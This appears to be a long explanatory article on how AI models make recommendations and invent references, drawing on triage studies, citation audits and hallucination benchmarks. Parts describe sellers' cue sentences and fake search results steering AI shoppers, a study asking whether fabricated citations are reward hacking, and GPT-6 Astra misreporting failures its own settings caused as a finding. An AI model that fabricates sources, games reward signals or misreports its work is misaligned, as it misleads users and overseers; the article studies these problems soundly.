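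Labels matter most when the options are close. In a similar test with job applicants, the best candidate met three criteria. When a weaker candidate who met two had an impressive endorsement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% to 73.5%. When the weaker candidates met only one, accuracy stayed at about 99% with or without the endorsement. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to recommend a hopeless product because of a badge, but people mostly want help with close choices, where they can't see the answer themselves.

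A warning reduces the problem. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge for itself, check claims of authority and ignore popular opinion, popularity labels lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 19.5.

### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of sellers' claims in monetary terms. They showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's value to the seller.

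When prices were equal, six kinds of added sentence each won at least 95% of choices. They differed much more in how large a price increase they could offset, which ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a £100 product, the weakest could offset an extra £1.60 and the strongest an extra £21.40.

Some of these sentences may be informative. A product "chosen by over 10,000 customers" could well be better than one with no such record, if the claim is true. But Buecheler and colleagues also compared "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which state the same fact. The favourable wording produced one of the largest price increases in the study, though nothing about the product justified it.

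The models also tended to choose whichever product came first. Buecheler and colleagues point out that this bias can look like indifference. If a model always picks the first option and a tester alternates the order, each product is chosen half the time, even though the model never compared them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found a similar effect in longer lists, where moving a product could drastically change how often an AI shopper bought it. The favoured positions differed between models, so a seller or shop can't exploit every model with one arrangement.

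Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested models that are no longer the best available, such as GPT-4o, and the models had to answer "Left" or "Right" without giving reasons. A shopper who asks for reasons might notice that a model recommended a product because of a best-seller claim, but loses that chance when an AI agent buys the product for them.

### A company that did not exist

Fractl also tested whether models could manage the most basic step of a recommendation, naming options that exist. According to ConsumerAffairs, Fractl invented a company with no website or customers and listed it with five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two others did so less often or with caveats. Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company.

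The models took the false information here from the material they received. A person who saw only those six results might also have shortlisted the company. But a person can look for its website or its customers, and would normally do so before choosing a mortgage lender. Fractl sells online marketing and benefits from attention to how AI tools choose brands, but its finding about Claude Fable 5 suggests that models can learn to make this check.

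### Naming the danger and advising the patient to wait

Researchers can compare explanation and advice more closely in medicine, because they can judge separately whether a system understood the problem and whether it recommended the right action. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

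The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether relatives had played down the symptoms. Three doctors independently set the correct advice. Half of the cases had a single right answer, and ChatGPT Health's accuracy on those depended heavily on what the answer was.

| Correct advice | Share of replies that gave it |
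|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 48.4% |

In the emergencies that ChatGPT Health got wrong, its explanations often included the reason the patient needed urgent care. For a severe asthma attack, it correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". But it then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In other replies, it correctly identified diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that is by definition an emergency, but still advised against going to hospital immediately.

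The headline figure, that the system undertriaged 52% of emergencies, comes from only two conditions. The system's advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 replies about asthma and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such error in 128 replies. Pooling the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 replies, or 17%, so the rate depends on which emergencies are tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing.

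The other 30 cases were borderline, and doctors considered either of two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable. In these cases, 96% of the replies were acceptable. But the advice changed in 13.3% of replies when relatives or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without such statements. Nearly all of the changed replies were still acceptable.

The written cases also gave the system clear information, which real patients may not. Ramaswamy and colleagues refer to controlled studies in which members of the public left out symptoms and misapplied advice even when the system's guidance was correct. A chatbot with accurate medical knowledge can therefore still fail someone who leaves out an important symptom or misunderstands its advice.

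### Finding out what the person needs

A good recommendation can depend more on asking the right question than on any fact in the answer. Adding test results and vital signs to the cases raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, although it didn't help with the emergencies. Someone describing a sore throat at home has no such results, so the system has to ask for the information it needs or account for what is missing.

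*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with eight experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. Evaluators rated the best models' treatment recommendations as more appropriate than the experts', by 3.48 to 2.96. The experts scored higher for interviewing (gathering the relevant information efficiently), by 4.25 to 3.72. The comparison somewhat favours AI because it sets the best of 12 models against the experts' average.

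The experts also scored about 37 percentage points higher than the strongest specialist medical model on the study's objective measures of clinical competence, so the higher ratings for treatment are hard to interpret. An evaluator can find a recommendation appropriate even when it rests on an incomplete picture of the patient. Similarly, the consultants' wrong brand recommendations read better when they had used GPT-4.

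Shopping has the same problem in a milder form. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* used a standard prompt in which the customer had given no particular requirements and the model was to choose for "a typical person". Many real requests are nearly as vague. A chatbot that answers them immediately has to assume average preferences, which may not match anyone's.

### Deciding what matters

Ranking requires judging which facts deserve the most weight, and this is still difficult for current models in professional work. The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's tasks and marked the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis,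 than at open-ended tasks that need judgement.

A sound calculation can lead to a bad conclusion. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although the limit it had set caused them.

The next round of tests, in November, had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a particular problem for recommendations, because a model asked to review its own shortlist may simply approve it.

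These tasks came from one research organisation and were judged by its staff's standards, and they are very different from choosing a laptop. Models are also improving quickly. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. A basic chart has fairly definite requirements, whereas the importance of a finding depends on what the reader already knows and wants to decide.

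### Recommendations with a checkable answer

AI gives good advice in some settings, and the best evidence comes from cases where experts agree on the answer. In November 2025, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line. Overall, 90% of the three tools' recommendations matched the standard. ChatGPT and Gemini recommended hospital for all five emergencies, while the symptom checker recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure. Both AI tools were too cautious about a kidney infection.

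This result is more consistent with ChatGPT Health's failures than it first appears. The five emergencies included stroke, sepsis and a blood clot in the lung, which resemble the textbook cases that ChatGPT Health also handled without undertriage. Five cases are also too few to estimate how often a system would miss a real emergency.

A larger test in October 2026, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, found that six models gave the right level of urgency 89% of the time. Half of its 50 cases were emergencies, so a system that always answered "go to hospital" would have scored 50%. The models did much better, but they often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that patients could monitor at home. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, a review from June 2026, cites a comparison in which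 AI was more accurate than physicians at diagnosing actors playing patients in text conversations. Diagnosis is closer to explaining a problem than to advising on it, so this result doesn't necessarily extend to choosing a treatment.

People can check parts of almost any recommendation. A shopper can look up whether a phone still receives security updates, whether a laptop is in stock and under budget, and what this year's ISA allowance is. People can check some whole recommendations, such as a suggested spreadsheet formula, by trying them with little effort or risk. Medical triage has guidelines, and doctors largely agree on clear cases, though Ramaswamy and colleagues deliberately wrote half of their cases to have two acceptable answers.

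Other recommendations can't be tested this way. Nobody can look up the best novel for a particular reader, and two sensible people with the same facts may choose different careers. A customer may not learn for years whether a mortgage or a builder was a good choice, and even then won't know how the alternatives would have turned out. A chatbot can therefore give consistently mediocre advice on such choices, and neither its users nor the developers who learn from their ratings will have much chance to notice.

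## Why do systems invent references, book titles and court cases?

A reference is a kind of recommendation, since it picks out one work for a particular purpose. Unlike a recommendation of the best career, it can be checked, because the paper, book or court case either exists or doesn't. Chatbots still invent references because a reference consists almost entirely of exact details. A model can't recommend a book without giving its author and title, even when it is uncertain about them.

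### A paper made from real parts

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, took one such invention apart. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model recommended a paper that doesn't exist, but most of its parts have a real counterpart. (CLV, in the title, stands for customer lifetime value.)

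| Part | What GPT-4.1 gave | Nearest real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., and Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who published together in 2007 on product preferences |
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", a 2005 paper by three other people |
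| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | The journal exists |
| Year and volume | 2010, volume 12 | The journal's volume 9 dates from 2008 |

The invented title starts with the same four words as the real one and ends with a phrase that would suit hundreds of marketing papers. Both real surnames have the wrong initials. The volume number is about right for the year.

Niimi infers from the resemblance that GPT-4.1 merged several real entries into one. Nobody traced how the model produced the reference, and other papers may have contributed. But the explanation fits an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on invented biographies. That model learned what birth dates look like before it learned which person each date belonged to. GPT-4.1 had evidently learned which names, journals and phrases occur in marketing research, but not which of them belong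 together.

### In court and in print

In the best-known legal example, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The citation for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named a real airline and a real court, but its volume and page number belong to a different case. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT said it was. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

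In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which ten of the 15 books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list for a syndicated supplement and not checked it. The AI attributed the invented books to real, famous authors, crediting Isabel Allende with *Tidewater Dreams*, for example. The five real books were older, much-discussed novels, including Ian McEwan's *Atonement* and Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*.

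Invented references have also spread through scientific publishing. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. These references disproportionately credit prominent scholars, much as the reading list credited Allende. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, mention a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were invented. Two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers, according to *CiteAnchor* (2026).

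### Six literature reviews on three disorders

If invention depends on how familiar a subject is, the same request should produce more invented references for a lesser-known subject. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this within a single field in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to write literature reviews on three disorders: major depression, which has a vast literature; binge eating disorder, which has a moderate one; and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, which researchers have studied much less.

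For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote a general overview and a review covering only digital treatments, such as apps and online therapy. The researchers requested about 2,000 words and at least 20 references for each review. They then searched for all 176 references in several databases, and when they couldn't find one, they looked through the journal issue that was supposed to contain the paper. The table shows how many references in each review did not exist.

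| Review | Major depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 of 35 (3%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | 10 of 31 (32%) |
| Digital treatments | 3 of 33 (9%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Both | 4 of 68 (6%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The type of task stayed the same and only the disorder changed, so the gap between 6% and nearly 30% is good evidence that familiarity matters. But the two less familiar disorders have almost the same rate, even though one has a larger literature.

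The evidence about specialised requests is much weaker. GPT-4o invented more references in the specialised reviews of depression and binge eating disorder than in the general ones, but fewer in the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder. Only the difference for binge eating disorder was statistically significant. Without that disorder, GPT-4o invented 7 of the 50 references in the specialised reviews (14%) and 11 of the 66 in the general ones (17%), so the apparent effect of specialisation comes from a single review with 24 references.

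Many of the real references also contained mistakes. Every detail was right in 64% of those for depression (41 of 64), 60% for binge eating disorder (26 of 43) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (10 of 34). (The paper's abstract gives 20 of 34 for the last, which contradicts the paper's table.) Altogether, 77 of the 176 references were real and fully correct, so 56% were invented or wrong in some detail.

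Each cell of the table represents one reply, and GPT-4o might have done better or worse if Linardon and colleagues had asked again. References in the same reply probably share causes of error, but the statistical tests treat them as independent. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although the contrast with depression appears in both kinds of review.

A working link does not prove that a reference is real. GPT-4o gave a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a paper online, for 33 of its invented references. Twenty-one of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles.

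### Citation counts and near-perfect recall

Niimi measured familiarity more finely, by how often other papers cite a work. GPT-4.1 recommended 100 papers, five on each of twenty computer science topics. Niimi checked each one by hand and found that 19 did not exist. For the other 81, Niimi scored how closely GPT-4.1's details matched the real ones, using a program that compares the meanings of texts. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. Above about 1,000 citations, the details matched almost word for word. A paper's details appear again in the reference list of each paper that cites it, and models memorize facts through this kind of repetition in training.

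The correlation leaves out the 19 wholly invented papers because they have no real details to compare. It therefore shows that GPT-4.1 describes famous papers more accurately, but is only indirect evidence that it invents fewer of them. The prompt also required structured data with no explanation, which left no room to say that the model knew of no suitable papers, although it could leave uncertain fields blank.

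A similar difference appears between types of publication. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-4 write short essays on 42 broad topics in April 2023. It invented 8% of the books it cited, 18% of the articles and 70% of the book chapters, though it cited only 23 chapters. A book's title appears in shops, reviews and library catalogues, while a chapter's title may appear in little more than the table of contents. Asking for books is therefore not risky in itself. The essays could draw on standard works, whereas a summer reading list calls for fairly recent novels.

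### Right title, wrong co-authors

Many references that AI systems give are only partly correct. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models 69 passages from biomedical papers, each with one reference removed, and asked for the missing reference. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96% of the time, but a fully correct list of authors only 52% of the time. The models typically got the first author right and invented the rest.

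When GPT-4.1 cited a real paper, "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", it correctly put Xuezhe Ma first but then listed four people who did not write the paper. One likely reason is that other papers usually refer to such work in their text as "Ma et al.", which leaves out the other authors. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that in every model tested, authors were the least reliable detail, followed by the journal or conference, while titles and years were the most reliable.

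Linardon and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Among the references they classed as real, the author list was wrong least often (15%) and the DOI most often (38%). Different definitions probably explain much of this. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as real if its title matched, so they recorded invented co-authors as an error in a real reference. Linardon and colleagues required both the title and the authors to match closely, so they would have classed some of the same references as inventions. Invention rates from different studies can't be compared without checking what each study counted.

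### The effect of asking for sources

People often ask for references to get a more trustworthy answer, but the request can make the answer less trustworthy. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, some only pretrained and others also post-trained. Among the post-trained versions, an estimated 34% of replies to the plain question contained at least one citation that was invented or didn't support the claim. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the figure rose to 74%.

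A longer answer has more room for references, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length but didn't mention sources. The rate was 28 percentage points lower than when the prompt requested citations, which suggests that the request itself matters. The absolute rates were high partly because a third of the questions concerned things that don't exist and another third concerned works that few people cite.

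Naboulsi's explanation resembles the argument about benchmarks that reward guessing. If the people or programs that score answers in post-training favor those with sources but don't check the sources, an invented source scores as well as a real one. Naboulsi built a simple scoring program that used only the surface features of citations, and it rated the post-trained versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been following an instruction to supply citations. Only an experiment that changed the rewards during training could distinguish between these explanations.

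The number of references requested seems to matter too. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested several tools on questions about heart disease. None of them invented anything in lists of up to ten references. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh place. Nine were in response to a request for 22 articles on an emerging topic. A model can name the famous papers first, but a new or obscure subject has too few of them to fill a long list.

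### Newer models without web search

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three assistants on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or neurological illness. In March 2026, with web search turned off, they asked each assistant for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics and told it not to invent anything. Two specialists who didn't know which model had produced each reference then checked all 300.

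| Model | References with any error | Wholly invented references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

The three models together invented 7% of the references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, which very large trials have studied, and 50% of those on combined brain monitoring, which has no large randomised trials. We would expect this if models invented fewer references on familiar subjects, but Seifi and Seyfi noticed the pattern only afterwards, and each model gave just ten references per topic. The averages also hide a lot of variation, as Grok-4 made no errors on one topic and got every reference wrong on two others.

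Other tests from 2026 gave very different rates. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, five models released that year invented 35% of the missing references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, at 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time, and 21% of the references it did give were invented. The test may be unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 passages came from published papers in which the original reference was invented, so those passages may have no obvious real source.

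GPT-5.5 did better when it could choose what to cite. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) tested it on 1,000 papers, giving it each paper's title and abstract and asking for 20 relevant references. At the low reasoning setting, 78% of the references clearly matched a real publication and 12% did not have even a possible match. At the high setting, the figures were 85% and 7%. Some of the unmatched references may be real works missing from the databases used for checking.

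The older rates are therefore a poor guide to any particular model today, but models still invent references. GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in 2023, and GPT-5.3 invented 27% in 2026. GPT-4 was writing essays on broad topics such as Stonehenge and Brexit, while GPT-5.3 had to find recent papers in a narrow medical specialty, so the higher rate doesn't show that models have become worse.

The most recent models have nearly stopped inventing sections of Thai statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models in November on questions from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940 sections and Gemini 4 Argon cited 3,692, and each invented one. The weakest open model invented 53% of the sections it cited.

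AI models are more likely to cite a real statute section than a real court case. Sections have consecutive numbers, so a wrong number often still belongs to a real section, whereas a made-up pair of opponents is unlikely to match a real case. The real section may still be the wrong one, though. Working from memory, nearly all the commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 means citing exactly the sections that the court relied on.

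### References from systems that search

A system that searches can copy a reference from a page instead of rebuilding it from memory. With a search tool, all 13 commercial models in the Thai test had invention rates at or near zero. Several of the small open models still invented sections because they rarely or never used the tool.

AI systems that can search the web still invent some references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checked the web addresses that AI systems cited. Eight models with search invented 4.8% of them. Two research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, together invented 10.7%. The rate was 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. The paper suggests that an agent may blend the patterns of addresses it has seen into a plausible new one, much as GPT-4.1 blended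 marketing papers.

A real reference can also fail to support the sentence it follows, and checking only that the source exists won't reveal this error. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found it in 6.4% of cases when a model relied only on the short extracts in its search results, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened the page it cited.

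## How far do web search and newer models change the pattern?

Many of the tests described so far used models that are now at least a year old, and most of those models answered from memory. A newer model can make fewer errors because it has learned more, or because it guesses less when it lacks the information. Guessing less matters more for obscure subjects, since a model can learn much more law and medicine and still have no information about the railway engineer.

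### Separating knowledge from guessing

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the two separately in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). They used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, and to revise or remove ambiguous ones. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. To answer one of them, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton.

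Models answer from memory, without tools. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance, or a need for more context, is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For the coke question, 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four groups, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

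hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get fully right. A rate of 60% means that the model answered 60% of those questions wrongly and abstained or was partly right on the other 40%, not that 60% of all its answers were wrong.

The net score subtracts one point for each error. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, that penalty means a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The instructions don't mention the penalty, so the model isn't told how sure it should be before answering.

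### From November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The table compares two models from that month with Anthropic's most accurate models in September and December 2026. Some of its figures are calculated from the published ones.

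| Date and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| November 2025, GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

The December figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which gives Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 answered 12% of the questions wrongly. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%, which is still over half.

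The September figures, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, use the original questions and are directly comparable with the 2025 figures. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new set, so the change probably hides some of the progress between September and December.

Anthropic's leading model gave far fewer wrong answers in December 2026 than a year earlier, but only because it answered more questions correctly. When it lacked the right answer, it guessed at least as often as before. This doesn't necessarily mean it got worse at recognising when it can't answer correctly, because the questions it still misses are the hardest for it, and any mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of its apparent errors as real errors become rarer.

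OpenAI's models followed a different pattern. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which guessed much less, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. In November a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the new question set (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

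Google's models changed the most. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which means Gemini's rate was around 80% or higher. In December 2026, two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium reasoning and Argon at high, each had a rate of 4%. A model can therefore know a lot and still abstain. The large differences between current models suggest that how often they guess depends heavily on how developers train them.

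This caution lowers the Gemini models' net scores. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different reasoning settings. The lowest of the three scored 64 points, so neither Gemini model can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. But the ranking depends on the penalty for errors. If each error lost three points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43, and a Gemini model that answered only half of the questions correctly would score 50 − 6 = 44.

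A model that knows little can also get a low hallucination rate simply by refusing many questions. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, but it answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, so most of the answers it gave were false.

Developers' own hallucination rates can measure something different from Artificial Analysis's. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 51%, but it uses deliberately hard questions and calculates its rate only over those that a model didn't get right. Both measures showed an improvement. OpenAI's rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.2% before the correction and 9.4% after it.

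### Better on average, still risky on obscure subjects

If a model can correctly answer ten of 100 questions about minor engineers and guesses on 57% of the rest, as Fable 5.2 did in the test, it will give about 51 wrong answers. It would give about four at a Gemini 4 model's rate of 4%, and about 43 at Claude 4.1 Opus's rate of 48%. Claude 4.1 Opus would therefore give fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, even though it is older and had a far lower net score. In practice, Fable 5.2 would probably answer more than ten correctly, but that advantage shrinks as the subject becomes more obscure.

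This calculation assumes that a model guesses as often about engineers as about the test's questions, which may not be true. AA-Omniscience tests hard details of established fields, and its questions aren't sorted by how well known their subjects are. A model will usually recognise the subject of such a question, which seems to make it less likely to abstain. It might abstain more often when the engineer's name is completely unfamiliar.

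An overall score can also hide differences between fields. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Artificial Analysis shows each field's results relative to the best and worst models in that field, so the results help someone choose a model for legal questions but don't show whether models in general are more reliable on law than on health.

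Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were generally more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. All their questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The gains since 2025 may therefore be smaller for other languages, where models have less text to learn from.

### What a search can find

Web search makes the biggest difference when an answer is newer than the training text. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026 on multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC news. On questions from the US and Canada service, the chatbots chose the right answer from five options 51% to 61% of the time without search and 89% to 97% with it.

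Search can also reveal that nothing exists under a name. A model working from memory can judge PhantomBench's invented terms only by how familiar they seem, whereas a model with search can look for pages that use them. McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes an informal trial from September 2025 in which its writer asked Consensus, a tool that searches scientific papers before answering, about an invented disease, "venous vitreous adenoma". Consensus found no relevant research.

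But when the writer asked about treating another invented disease, "rectal meningioma", Consensus replied that research was "limited" because the disease was "extremely rare". Meningiomas grow in the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, so one in the rectum makes little sense. The tool attributed the lack of papers to rarity, when the more likely explanation was that the disease didn't exist.

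A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence in some fields than in others. Medical databases would normally list a real disease, so finding no record of one is a good reason to doubt that it exists. Finding nothing about a railway engineer is much weaker evidence that he never existed, because his only obituary may never have been put online.

### The right subject on the wrong page

When chatbots can search the web, their errors come mainly from failing to find the right page rather than from faulty memory. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to classify the 1,497 errors in their main test. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found no useful page, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. It had misread the correct source in only 3.3%. The exact shares are uncertain, because the three models' classifications all matched for just over half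 of the errors.

One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure was 7% in the BBC's Hindi article but 10% to 12% in the English-language sources the chatbots used. Such an answer may be reasonable, since two sources can count different groups or years. But it is wrong for somebody who wants the figure in a particular report, even though its citation leads to a real page that supports it.

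When the chatbots failed to find a useful page, the question was usually about a very local detail or a little-known name. All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five languages. Hindi questions were often about village incidents or local administration, and for these the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The test itself may explain part of the gap, because every request came from a server in the United States and the BBC's Hindi service carries more local news.

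The high scores also depend on the multiple-choice format. In a one-day check, accuracy across the six chatbots fell from 87% to about 70% when they had to answer without options. Mistakes in the question lowered accuracy even more. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail of a real event, such as who had said something, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19% and Grok 4's to 70%, both from at least 88% on ordinary questions. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, so the figures don't show how often ordinary mistakes would have this effect.

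People asking about an obscure subject are probably more likely to make such mistakes, because they know less about it and are less able to notice them. A search can also return false pages. In Fractl's experiment, most of the models recommended a company that existed only in simulated search results.

### When a model prefers its memory

A model can find the right page without using it. *Retrieved but Not Read* tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's lightest GPT-5.6 model, confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had replaced him in March. Luna had run one search, opened none of the 18 results and cited an outdated article on PayPal's website.

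Across seven model configurations, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had read only the extracts in its search results, and 1.3% of the time when it had opened and cited a page. The two groups may have involved different kinds of question, so the comparison doesn't prove that opening a page prevents errors. Better evidence comes from a direct test in which Google's open model Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, but none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt, down from 16.

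The researchers then examined how strongly Qwen3-8B favoured the old and new clubs at successive stages of its computation. When the model answered incorrectly, the new club often ranked higher at first, but the old one overtook it in the last stages. The page had therefore affected the model without overriding what it had learned in training. Such errors should mostly affect subjects the model knows something about. It has no old answer to fall back on for an engineer it has never encountered, although it may still confuse him with somebody better known.

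### News answers under review by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced one of the largest international reviews of AI answers to news questions, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

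At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), and included claims that the cited page doesn't support and answers with no source. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the other three assistants exceeded 24%, so Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate.

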